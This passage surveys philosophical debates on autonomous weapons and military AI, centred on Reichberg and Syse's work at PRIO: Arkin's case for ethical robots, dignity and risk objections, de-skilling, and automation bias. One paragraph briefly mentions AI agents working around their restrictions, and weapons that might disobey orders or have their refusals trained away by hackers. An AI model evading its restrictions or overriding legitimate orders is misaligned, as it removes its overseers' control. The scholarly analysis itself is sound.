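Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the main argument in favour. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) he predicts that robots will be able to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It can have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before it shoots. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which Arkin thinks helped cause the USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might prevent some.

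Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

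The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short and that this is linked to anger, but it offers no evidence about robots. Arkin compares real soldiers with a machine that did not yet exist, and he lists the obstacles to building it, including how to tell combatants from civilians and how to turn the laws of war into something a computer can apply.

Reichberg and Syse describe two ways of attempting the second task. Engineers can write a moral theory into the software as rules, or they can let a system learn good patterns of behaviour from experience, roughly as children acquire virtues. Rules may conflict, and a machine has to recognise which facts make a rule relevant. A robot forbidden to let people come to harm might mistake a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier for an attacker. Learning might avoid some of these problems, but in 2021 they thought a robot with anything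 like a soldier's virtues was still far off.

### Prudence and emotion

One objection is that no amount of programming could be enough, because a robot would lack prudence, the trained ability to judge rightly in a particular situation. Aristotle called this *phronesis*, and Aquinas thought war needed its own form of it, military prudence. Much of what happens on a battlefield is unpredictable, above all the free choices of other people, so general knowledge never settles what to do next. In Aristotle's account, well-ordered desire makes up for the missing knowledge. The intellect grasps that soldiers must never intentionally harm noncombatants, while the will, which is drawn to particular things, directs attention to a particular person the soldier does not want to hurt. A machine has no will, the argument goes, so it can never have prudence and cannot be a trustworthy substitute for a soldier.

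Reichberg and Syse present this argument with some sympathy, drawing partly on Reichberg's work on Aquinas. But they say in a note that the claim about the will is "not self-evident" and that they are only describing the argument. They report no direct reply to it.

Machines may be unable to want anything, as the objection claims, but it does not follow that they must choose targets worse than people do. A system could pick out the morally important features of a scene without caring about them. In an example from elsewhere in the chapter, a Soviet colonel's computer indicated, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched missiles. He suspected a fault and called the operators of the ground-based systems, who had detected nothing. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. The colonel showed good judgment, but much of it consisted of doubting one source and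 checking another. Engineers can try to build a machine that does the same, and test whether it works.

A related objection is to Arkin's assumption that people judge best without emotion, an idea Reichberg and Syse trace to the Stoics. Opponents answer that emotion also corrects bad reasoning. Soldiers moved by mercy have refused wrongful orders or helped enemies whose deaths would have achieved nothing. A machine without feelings would lack this check, and would commit atrocities if someone hacked it and ordered it to.

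Both sides can point to real cases, since the anger in Arkin's survey is as much an emotion as mercy is. Newer machines do not affect the philosophical premise that good judgment requires feeling, but they make the empirical claim that a machine cannot depart from its instructions less plausible. The chapter describes a machine that follows a preprogrammed course by "sequential reasoning alone", and repeats two other writers' view that it is hard to imagine one overriding its software. That description fits a program made of explicit rules. By 2026, however, developers routinely train language models to refuse certain instructions, and agents built on such models sometimes work around their restrictions. A weapon could therefore be trained to tend to refuse unlawful orders without feeling any mercy.

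This only partly supports Arkin's case. Someone who gains control of the software may be able to train the refusals away, so the worry about hacking remains. A weapon that can disobey orders may also do so when the orders are right.

### Dignity and the no-go zone

Some people think being killed by a machine is an indignity, even for a soldier whom a human enemy could rightly kill. In Syse's journal in 2013, Johnson and Axinn compared a robot to "a high-tech mousetrap", which may be acceptable for killing mice but not people. Reichberg and Syse connect this with an essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even killing in war can be a relation between persons. A soldier attacks his enemy for a reason the enemy can understand, which is that each is trying to kill the other, but a machine cannot take part in such a relation.

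Reichberg and Syse report two replies. The first is that this picture of war belongs to the age of chivalry, and that many fighters today regard their enemies as criminals or terrorists rather than equals. The second is that armies already kill impersonally. Bombs dropped from a great height and booby traps involve no encounter between people, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them except where they endanger civilians or cause lasting suffering.

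The authors themselves criticize an exception that Johnson and Axinn allow. Johnson and Axinn oppose offensive autonomous weapons, which go out and look for human targets, but accept defensive ones. For example, an army might close off the ground around a depot, announce this well in advance, and install an autonomous gun turret that fires on anyone who enters. If the turret kills a man who walks in, Johnson and Axinn think this can be permissible, because he had been warned and the army could assume that anyone who entered was hostile. They see the turret as a more advanced version of an electric fence.

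But no human being decided to kill this man. If a machine's decision to kill inherently violates dignity, the warning should make no difference, because he dies the same way with or without it. If the warning does make the killing acceptable, then what matters is whether the target knowingly took part in hostilities. Reichberg and Syse point out that soldiers in a publicly known war also meet that condition, because they know the enemy may attack them once they step onto the battlefield. They have chosen to enter it just as the intruder chose to enter the turret's perimeter. By this reasoning, an offensive weapon could kill them as permissibly as the turret killed him, provided it can distinguish them from civilians.

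This is a good argument against Johnson and Axinn's combination of views, but it does not refute the dignity objection itself. Someone who holds that objection could drop the exception and condemn the turret too. The comparison is also imperfect, because a person can stay out of a marked zone, while a conscript may have no choice about entering a battle, and the fighting may move to where he is. The turret is itself open to objection, since the next person to enter its zone might be a lost child or a soldier trying to surrender.

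Sparrow later defended a version of the objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He concedes that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in certain restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but he still tries to justify the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it. His position is more defensible than Johnson and Axinn's because it does not depend on denying that such weapons might work.

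### Killing without risk

The remaining objection of principle starts from what the political theorist Michael Walzer named the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in battle, whichever side's cause is just. On this view, soldiers are instruments of their states and need not hate each other. An enemy soldier may be morally innocent, but soldiers may kill him in self-defence because each side is a danger to the other. The legal scholar Paul Kahn concluded that this right to kill depends on both sides being at risk. If one army sends robots against human soldiers, its own people are in no danger and, by this argument, lose their right to kill.

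Arkin answers that robots may eventually fight only other robots. Reichberg and Syse themselves doubt that this would make war bloodless. Unless both states had agreed to surrender if their robots lost, the losing side would carry on with human soldiers, and the same inequality would return.

Other critics reject the moral equality of combatants. They argue that if only the side with a just cause has a right to fight, it may protect its soldiers as completely as it can, so long as its weapons do not attack civilians. James Cook, who later became Syse's co-editor, offered a simpler reply that is compatible with moral equality. He argued that people should not romanticise risk and death when technology can protect their own troops. Reichberg and Syse do not choose between these positions and say only that the debate is lively. Syse had written a separate chapter on the moral equality of combatants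 in 2015.

Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, point out an odd consequence of the argument from risk. Every army tries to endanger the enemy while protecting itself, so if mutual danger is what makes killing legitimate, armies are always trying to bring about a situation in which they may no longer fight. Kahn called this the paradox of riskless warfare. Rebera and Wood think there are good grounds for rejecting his strong claims, and note that other philosophers base the right to kill on what the enemy is liable for, or on rights. The argument also has an internal difficulty, because defence includes the defence of others, and a soldier who is perfectly safe may still be protecting civilians who are in danger.

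Rebera and Wood also note that earlier weapons raised similar worries. A church council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" in 1139, but soldiers went on to accept the crossbow, and later the rifle and the bomber, and still valued courage and mercy. Rebera and Wood accept that weapons that greatly reduce risk can still change what is permissible. An operator far from danger has more time and calm to think than a soldier under fire, and so has less excuse for a mistake.

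They also correct a factual assumption in much of the philosophical writing, that the drone pilot is thousands of kilometres from the target. In Ukraine many pilots work close to the front line and are in almost constant danger of being killed, and American drone units at forward bases in Afghanistan sometimes came under mortar fire. Drone warfare is therefore often not riskless. But these drones have human pilots, whom an army might be able to withdraw if it had fully autonomous weapons, and that would make the question of principle more pressing.

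### The practical arguments

Most of the remaining disagreement is about consequences. The optimists expect robots to attack from closer range and with greater precision, because nobody has to worry about losing them. Robots could take risks that soldiers often avoid in order to protect civilians, and could disable enemies instead of killing them. Autonomous weapons also need fewer operators and can work where radio links fail, such as deep under the sea. B. J. Strawser, an American philosopher, argued in 2010 that using unmanned weapons may be a duty if they are likely to reduce deaths and suffering significantly.

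The pessimists reply that leaders who expect few casualties will start more wars. Bredesen mentions a counterargument from the Norwegian anthology that an enemy may be deterred from starting a war if it knows drones make force easier to use. The pessimists also expect an arms race in which states neglect safety, and they fear that swarms of cheap drones could kill civilians on the scale of a nuclear weapon. Hackers might take over even a well-designed system, and less scrupulous armies might never program theirs to obey the law.

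Irregular fighters often look like civilians, and in 2021 Reichberg and Syse reported the view that people can see whether someone is angry or afraid while machines largely cannot. This was already debatable, since the introduction to the same book, by von Braun and colleagues, named the use of facial recognition data to infer people's feelings as a pressing ethical issue. Current AI models can describe a facial expression or a tone of voice, so the general claim is out of date, though doing this reliably through smoke or from a distance is harder. Even reading emotions perfectly would not show who is a combatant, because a civilian approaching a checkpoint may be as frightened as a fighter about to attack it.

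The objection that nobody can fully predict how a complex system will behave has lasted better. Reichberg and Syse attributed this unpredictability partly to the millions of lines of code in such systems, written by teams in which no single programmer understands the whole. Systems that learn from data get much of their behaviour from training, so reading their code reveals even less about what they will do in an unfamiliar situation.

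The chapter does not conclude whether autonomous weapons would do more good than harm. It notes that the optimists' case depends on machines that can reliably tell targets apart, and that the pessimists doubt such machines will come soon. In the introduction to the volume, the editors, von Braun and colleagues, took a more definite position. They wrote that nobody should deploy a lethal autonomous weapon that operates unsupervised, given the technical competence of the time and for the foreseeable future. Reichberg, as one of the editors, endorsed this recommendation, but Syse did not write the introduction, so it is not evidence of his view.

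In *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, Reichberg and Syse (2024) return to the arguments for and against autonomous weapons but give more attention to safety. They distinguish deliberate misuse from accidents, and call for rigorous testing early in a system's design, followed by changes based on what soldiers find when they train with it. They also examine machines that only recommend targets and leave the decision to a person, who may trust the advice too readily or receive more information than anyone can assess.

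## What AI does to the soldiers who use it

Reichberg and Syse argue that the debate on autonomous weapons neglects how working with AI changes soldiers' judgment and character. They think ethicists must ask about this as well as whether to permit such weapons. In their 2021 chapter, they say that ethical research on the "force mix", the military term for humans and machines working together in combat, has fallen behind the technology. They propose virtue ethics as an especially useful approach. Armies already use it in training. It is also flexible, because it starts from the qualities a person needs in a particular role, and a soldier's role changes when the equipment does.

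The chapter ends with four questions for further research. One is which human qualities must keep guiding decisions in war, and how armies can prevent de-skilling, which means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. For example, officers who no longer practise telling fighters from civilians could lose the ability to do so. Another question is how AI will change the value armies place on emotions such as fear, doubt and remorse.

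Reichberg and Syse also ask what kind of dialogue a person can have with a machine. In the Socratic tradition, people need dialogue to develop virtues and decide well, so it matters whether a system that handles language is a trustworthy partner. The question was partly speculative in 2021, but officers can now argue with a language model. Socrates expected people to say what they believed, though, and it is doubtful that a model believes anything. The remaining question is which virtues matter most in the force mix and whether AI changes them. Courage is an obvious example, because it used to mean facing danger and an operator may not be in any danger.

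### Rules or character

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2016 that automation makes virtue ethics less central to armed forces and calls for more attention to rules, because machines can be programmed to follow rules but cannot have virtues. According to his article's abstract on PhilArchive, virtue ethics suits soldiers who have to decide quickly, but unmanned weapons also change what it means to display virtue, and so weaken its basis in military institutions and culture.

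Reichberg and Syse reply that AI makes virtue more urgent, because it puts the soldier's own role and competence under pressure. Soldiers who delegate their judgment to machines may lose the ability to judge for themselves. This answers the point about programming, because although a machine may need rules, its operators still need judgment, especially to notice when the rules do not fit.

The reply deals less well with the point about institutions and culture. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practice, as builders learn by building. If software takes over much of the judging, soldiers may need prudence as much as ever but have fewer chances to practise it. Schulzke could therefore accept the reply and still doubt that armies can produce the character they need. Some armies intend to try. Gray reports in *Military Virtue in Practice* that the head of the Australian Army ordered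 a review of the profession in September 2024, partly to instil a virtue ethic fit for contemporary war.

### More than a tool?

Reichberg and Syse begin the 2021 chapter by assuming that AI is a tool without agency. Near the end, they write that a soldier's encounter with AI is more than the traditional one between user and tool. A traditional tool extends what its user already intends, whereas an AI system can learn and reach decisions that seem better than the user's own.

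The two statements are compatible if the first is about responsibility and the second about influence. A faulty map can lead a patrol into a minefield, but people don't hold the map responsible. A targeting system could likewise shape what an officer notices and decides without being accountable for it. Reichberg and Syse seem to be thinking of this effect on the user when they call the machine's decisions "seemingly superior".

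But AI's influence on soldiers makes responsibility harder to assign. It would be unfair to blame officers for not checking a recommendation if years of relying on the system had left them unable to check it. Some of the blame would then belong to whoever bought the system or cut the training.

The harder case is when the machine directs the soldier. Military writers often describe humans and machines fighting together as a centaur, with a human head in charge of a machine's body. In the US Army podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the opposite, a team of humans under the command of AI, which they call the minotaur. The AI would still be a tool of the generals who put it in charge, but the soldiers taking its orders could hardly regard it as their tool. Syse came close to this idea in 2023, when he and Martin Cook warned that a few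 specialists might come to understand and guide the main means of fighting while most soldiers became "mere tools in their operation".

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, wants to give soldiers "a new teammate" instead of a tool, according to Digital Watch's *The AI soldier and the ethics of war*. People expect a teammate to share the blame when something goes wrong, so Reichberg and Syse have a practical reason to keep their premise that AI is a tool, even if the word describes the soldier's experience poorly.

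### Prudence and storytelling

Syse wrote at greater length about the virtues with Cook, his former co-editor, in *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (2023). The paper starts with a scenario from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in which people keep using scientific words after losing the knowledge that gave them meaning. Syse and Cook fear that soldiers may one day speak of courage and proportionality in the same way, because the words will have little to do with what their machines are doing.

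To describe courage in an operator who is in no danger, Syse and Cook use a definition from Plato's *Laches*, that courage is knowing what one ought to fear. Operators can then show courage by working out the worst cases in advance and still carrying out a difficult mission. Socrates criticizes the definition because knowing what to fear seems to require knowing good and evil in general. Syse and Cook put this criticism aside, but it matters here because courage in this sense is hard to tell apart from prudence. Moderation, in their account, is mainly self-knowledge. People who control great power from a safe place can feel almost all-powerful, and need to remember how little of the system they may understand.

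Prudence includes judging how much risk and uncertainty to accept. Syse and Cook draw on interviews that one of them held with several commanders of ships with the Aegis combat system, which can defend a ship against incoming missiles without waiting for a human decision. The commanders were very reluctant to use its autonomous mode and would consider it only in the most contested environments. Syse and Cook also use the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet colonel who doubted a missile warning. He reasoned partly that a real attack would have involved more missiles, which he could do because he had a general idea of what such an attack would look like. An officer who had learned only to pass on alerts would have had nothing to compare the warning with, so the case also shows what could be lost through de-skilling.

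Petrov looks prudent because he was right. Syse and Cook concede that his hunch would have been a disaster for the Soviet Union if the missiles had been real. They think soldiers should learn when to trust a system and when to override it, much as soldiers already learn to recognise a faulty compass or a gun that is about to misfire. They do not want armies to train soldiers simply to distrust machines, since too much caution can also be lethal when there are only seconds to respond.

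Syse and Cook add good storytelling to the traditional virtues. They give the example of a restaurant visit, when one of them wondered whether he and his daughter had been there before. She told him to check Google, which showed that he had visited almost exactly a year earlier. He had at some point ticked a box allowing Google to use his location, but despite all the legal text, nobody had explained in ordinary terms what his consent would mean. Commanders and politicians may approve weapons with as little understanding. Syse and Cook therefore want philosophers, lawyers and others to work with engineers to explain what a system does, what it may lead to and what the alternatives are. They also suggest, perhaps half seriously, that arms manufacturers should employ a chief storytelling officer.

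Following Aristotle, Syse and Cook describe storytelling as a virtue that lies between two extremes, technical language that outsiders cannot follow and stories in which AI saves or destroys the world. It is debatable whether storytelling is a virtue or only a skill, because a gifted storyteller can also sell a bad weapon. Syse and Cook require the storyteller to be truthful and well informed, but then the moral value comes mostly from honesty and knowledge. A single vivid story can mislead people about how often something happens, so a commander deciding whether to trust a system also needs its error rate.

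#### Explanation and fear

Engineers use the term "explainable AI" for systems that people can understand and retrace. Syse and Cook consider this unrealistic in the strict sense, since most people cannot explain how their own car or computer works either. They ask instead for rigorous testing, so that users can predict what a system will do with a given input, and for commanders to keep monitoring the results. A person usually has time to agree or disagree when software identifies a tank or an artillery piece. There may be no time when a hypersonic missile approaches a ship, so the commander has to exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system to autonomous mode.

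The standard works best for tasks that recur often enough to test. An article in War on the Rocks discusses campaign planning, which is a different kind of task. In the American Civil War, General Sherman thought Grant's plan to take Vicksburg was unsound, but he followed orders and the plan worked. AI may come to propose strategies that look just as strange to commanders, who will not be able to follow the reasoning. Each campaign happens only once, so no record of earlier results could show whether to trust the plan. Syse and Cook's answer to the problem of explanation is therefore weakest for campaign planning, where a mistake could do the most harm.

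Syse and Cook end by discussing fear, which they are prepared to call a virtue when it is rational. States are in an arms race over military AI, and some may have little interest in a shared ethics, but all of them can see that the technology is dangerous. As with nuclear disarmament, shared fear might lead them to agree on limits, and eventually on international institutions that can enforce those limits. Hobbes, whom Syse studied for his doctorate, similarly thought that fear of violent death leads people to accept a common government. But fear of a rival also gives states a reason to arm faster, and they have no sovereign to submit to, which is how Hobbes's individuals escape this problem. Syse and Cook admit that an agreement on limits seemed unlikely when they wrote.

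### When a machine recommends a target

Syse and five co-authors also applied the approach to computer networks. *AI in Cyber Operations* (Helkala, Cook and colleagues, 2023) examines how AI tools affect the character and abilities of the experts who use them, for better and worse. Software that filters out thousands of harmless alerts gives analysts more time for the few that matter, but going through harmless alerts may be how beginners learn to recognise a dangerous one.

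In their 2024 chapter, Reichberg and Syse warn of excessive trust in AI, which takes two forms. Suppose software marks a house as an enemy command post while drone footage shows children playing in the yard. An officer who sees the children but approves the strike because the software is usually right shows automation bias, or trusting a machine over other evidence. An officer who never looks at the footage because the last fifty recommendations were correct shows automation complacency.

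The original mistake might come from overfitting, another problem Reichberg and Syse list. A system overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data, such as the flat roofs of command posts in one city. The human supervisor is there to catch such errors, but people have less reason to check a system that is seldom wrong, so better software can make them less careful. Information overload makes this worse. Reichberg and Syse conclude that virtue ethics can help assess how designers, machines and users interact, so the designer's character matters as well as the soldier's.

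### The projects at PRIO

Most of this work belongs to a series of research projects at PRIO. Syse has taken part in the three main ones but led none of them.

| Project | Dates | Funder | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring with Machines | January 2020 – December 2023 | Research Council of Norway | Reichberg |
| Digital Competence for Defense | November 2021 – October 2022 | Norwegian Ministry of Defence | Reichberg |
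| Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons | January 2025 – June 2028 | Research Council of Norway | Jovana Davidovic and Reichberg |

PRIO also lists Syse on a shorter project, Algor-ethics in the Emerging Battlespace (December 2020 to April 2021), and on the institute's AI Days in October 2023.

The first project aimed to produce moral guidelines for the use of AI in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, according to PRIO's *Warring with Machines*. Its outside members included both of Syse's American co-editors and a researcher from the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Lucas, Syse and colleagues edited a collection of ten articles from the project, *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023). Without Syse, Reichberg wrote about AI in planning for Cole, Howard and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (2024).

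Sigurd Hovd, who wrote his doctorate at PRIO with Reichberg as an adviser, challenges the usual way of thinking about de-skilling in his article for the collection. He argues that military virtues depend on professional roles and institutions, and that these are the most likely source of ethical de-skilling. PRIO's *Tools of War and Virtue* explains that soldiers reason morally through their roles, and that armies may have to reorganise those roles extensively to use AI. If Hovd is right, a course in prudence will not help an officer whose new job leaves no room to exercise it. Reichberg and Syse had already stressed the importance of a soldier's unit and surroundings, so they could accept much of this, but Hovd's argument gives less support to Syse and Cook's emphasis on education.

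#### The proposed advisory forum

The Ministry of Defence commissioned the second project. According to PRIO's *Digital Competence for Defense (DigiComp)*, the researchers examined which digital skills the armed forces lacked and whether the forces' digital training included enough ethics. PRIO wrote the resulting report with the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics and NTNU, a university in Trondheim. The report's key recommendation was a national advisory forum to examine the ethics of military AI. PRIO says representatives of the armed forces, several defence agencies and the arms manufacturer Kongsberg attended the ministry's seminar on the report.

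There is no public sign that the ministry created the forum. It published an AI strategy in October 2023, according to nordics.info's *Military Artificial Intelligence in Norway*. Forsvarsdepartementet's summary, *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren*, lists eleven ambitions, none of which is an ethics forum. The closest is a plan for arenas where the bodies that develop and use AI can share expertise and experience. Participants could discuss ethics there, but they would be discussing their own systems, whereas the report had asked for a body with a mandate to examine those systems. The ministry did adopt principles for responsible use of AI.

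#### Managing risk

The current project is more practical. According to PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, its members study the whole process of choosing and attacking a target, and the whole life of the software, to design risk assessments for manufacturers, buyers and regulators. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policies calling for "meaningful human control" need a careful account of the different ways people can exercise it. According to PRIO (2025), policy-makers should state why they want a human involved, in what way, and what exactly the policy governs. The answers affect the design, because someone assigned to catch errors needs time and independent information, while someone assigned to take responsibility needs the authority to refuse.

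### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Whether AI erodes military judgment is still mostly a matter of argument. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), AI leaves less time for human judgment, and commanders may rely on its recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril*, thinks that AI decision-support systems could change how people make calculations about violence and targeting, and with it the threshold for using force. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, recommends judging military AI by how well it fits into a team of humans and machines, as well as by the model's reliability. His approach suits the problem of complacency, in which an accurate system makes people careless. All three sources give reasons to expect harm or to look for it, but they do not measure it.

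An American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed 158 people, 120 of them children, according to *KI i krig er allerede ille nok* (Ali, 2026), a student's opinion piece in a Norwegian military magazine. Ali writes that an internal inquiry found that the school was registered as a military site. She says the AI system that helped to select targets did not detect that this information was out of date, and the people in the chain of command trusted the system blindly.

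If her account is correct, this was automation complacency with terrible results. It would not by itself show de-skilling, because people who fail to check a target may still know how to check one. Such mistakes also happen without AI. American officials blamed outdated maps for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. To find out whether AI erodes judgment, researchers would have to test officers who had used the system for a long time, without its help, and compare them with officers who had never used it.

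The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better compliance is the right goal. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), she writes that responsibility in war remains a human affair and that people should ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. She shares Reichberg and Syse's view of responsibility, but her question could count against a project for managing the risks of AI weapons if managing those risks makes armies more willing to use them.

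Syse appears to have made no public statement on AI in 2025 or 2026. According to PRIO, he spoke at Arendalsuka, a Norwegian political festival, in 2023 about machines as soldiers and military decision-makers. The 2024 chapter with Reichberg seems to be his latest publication on the subject.
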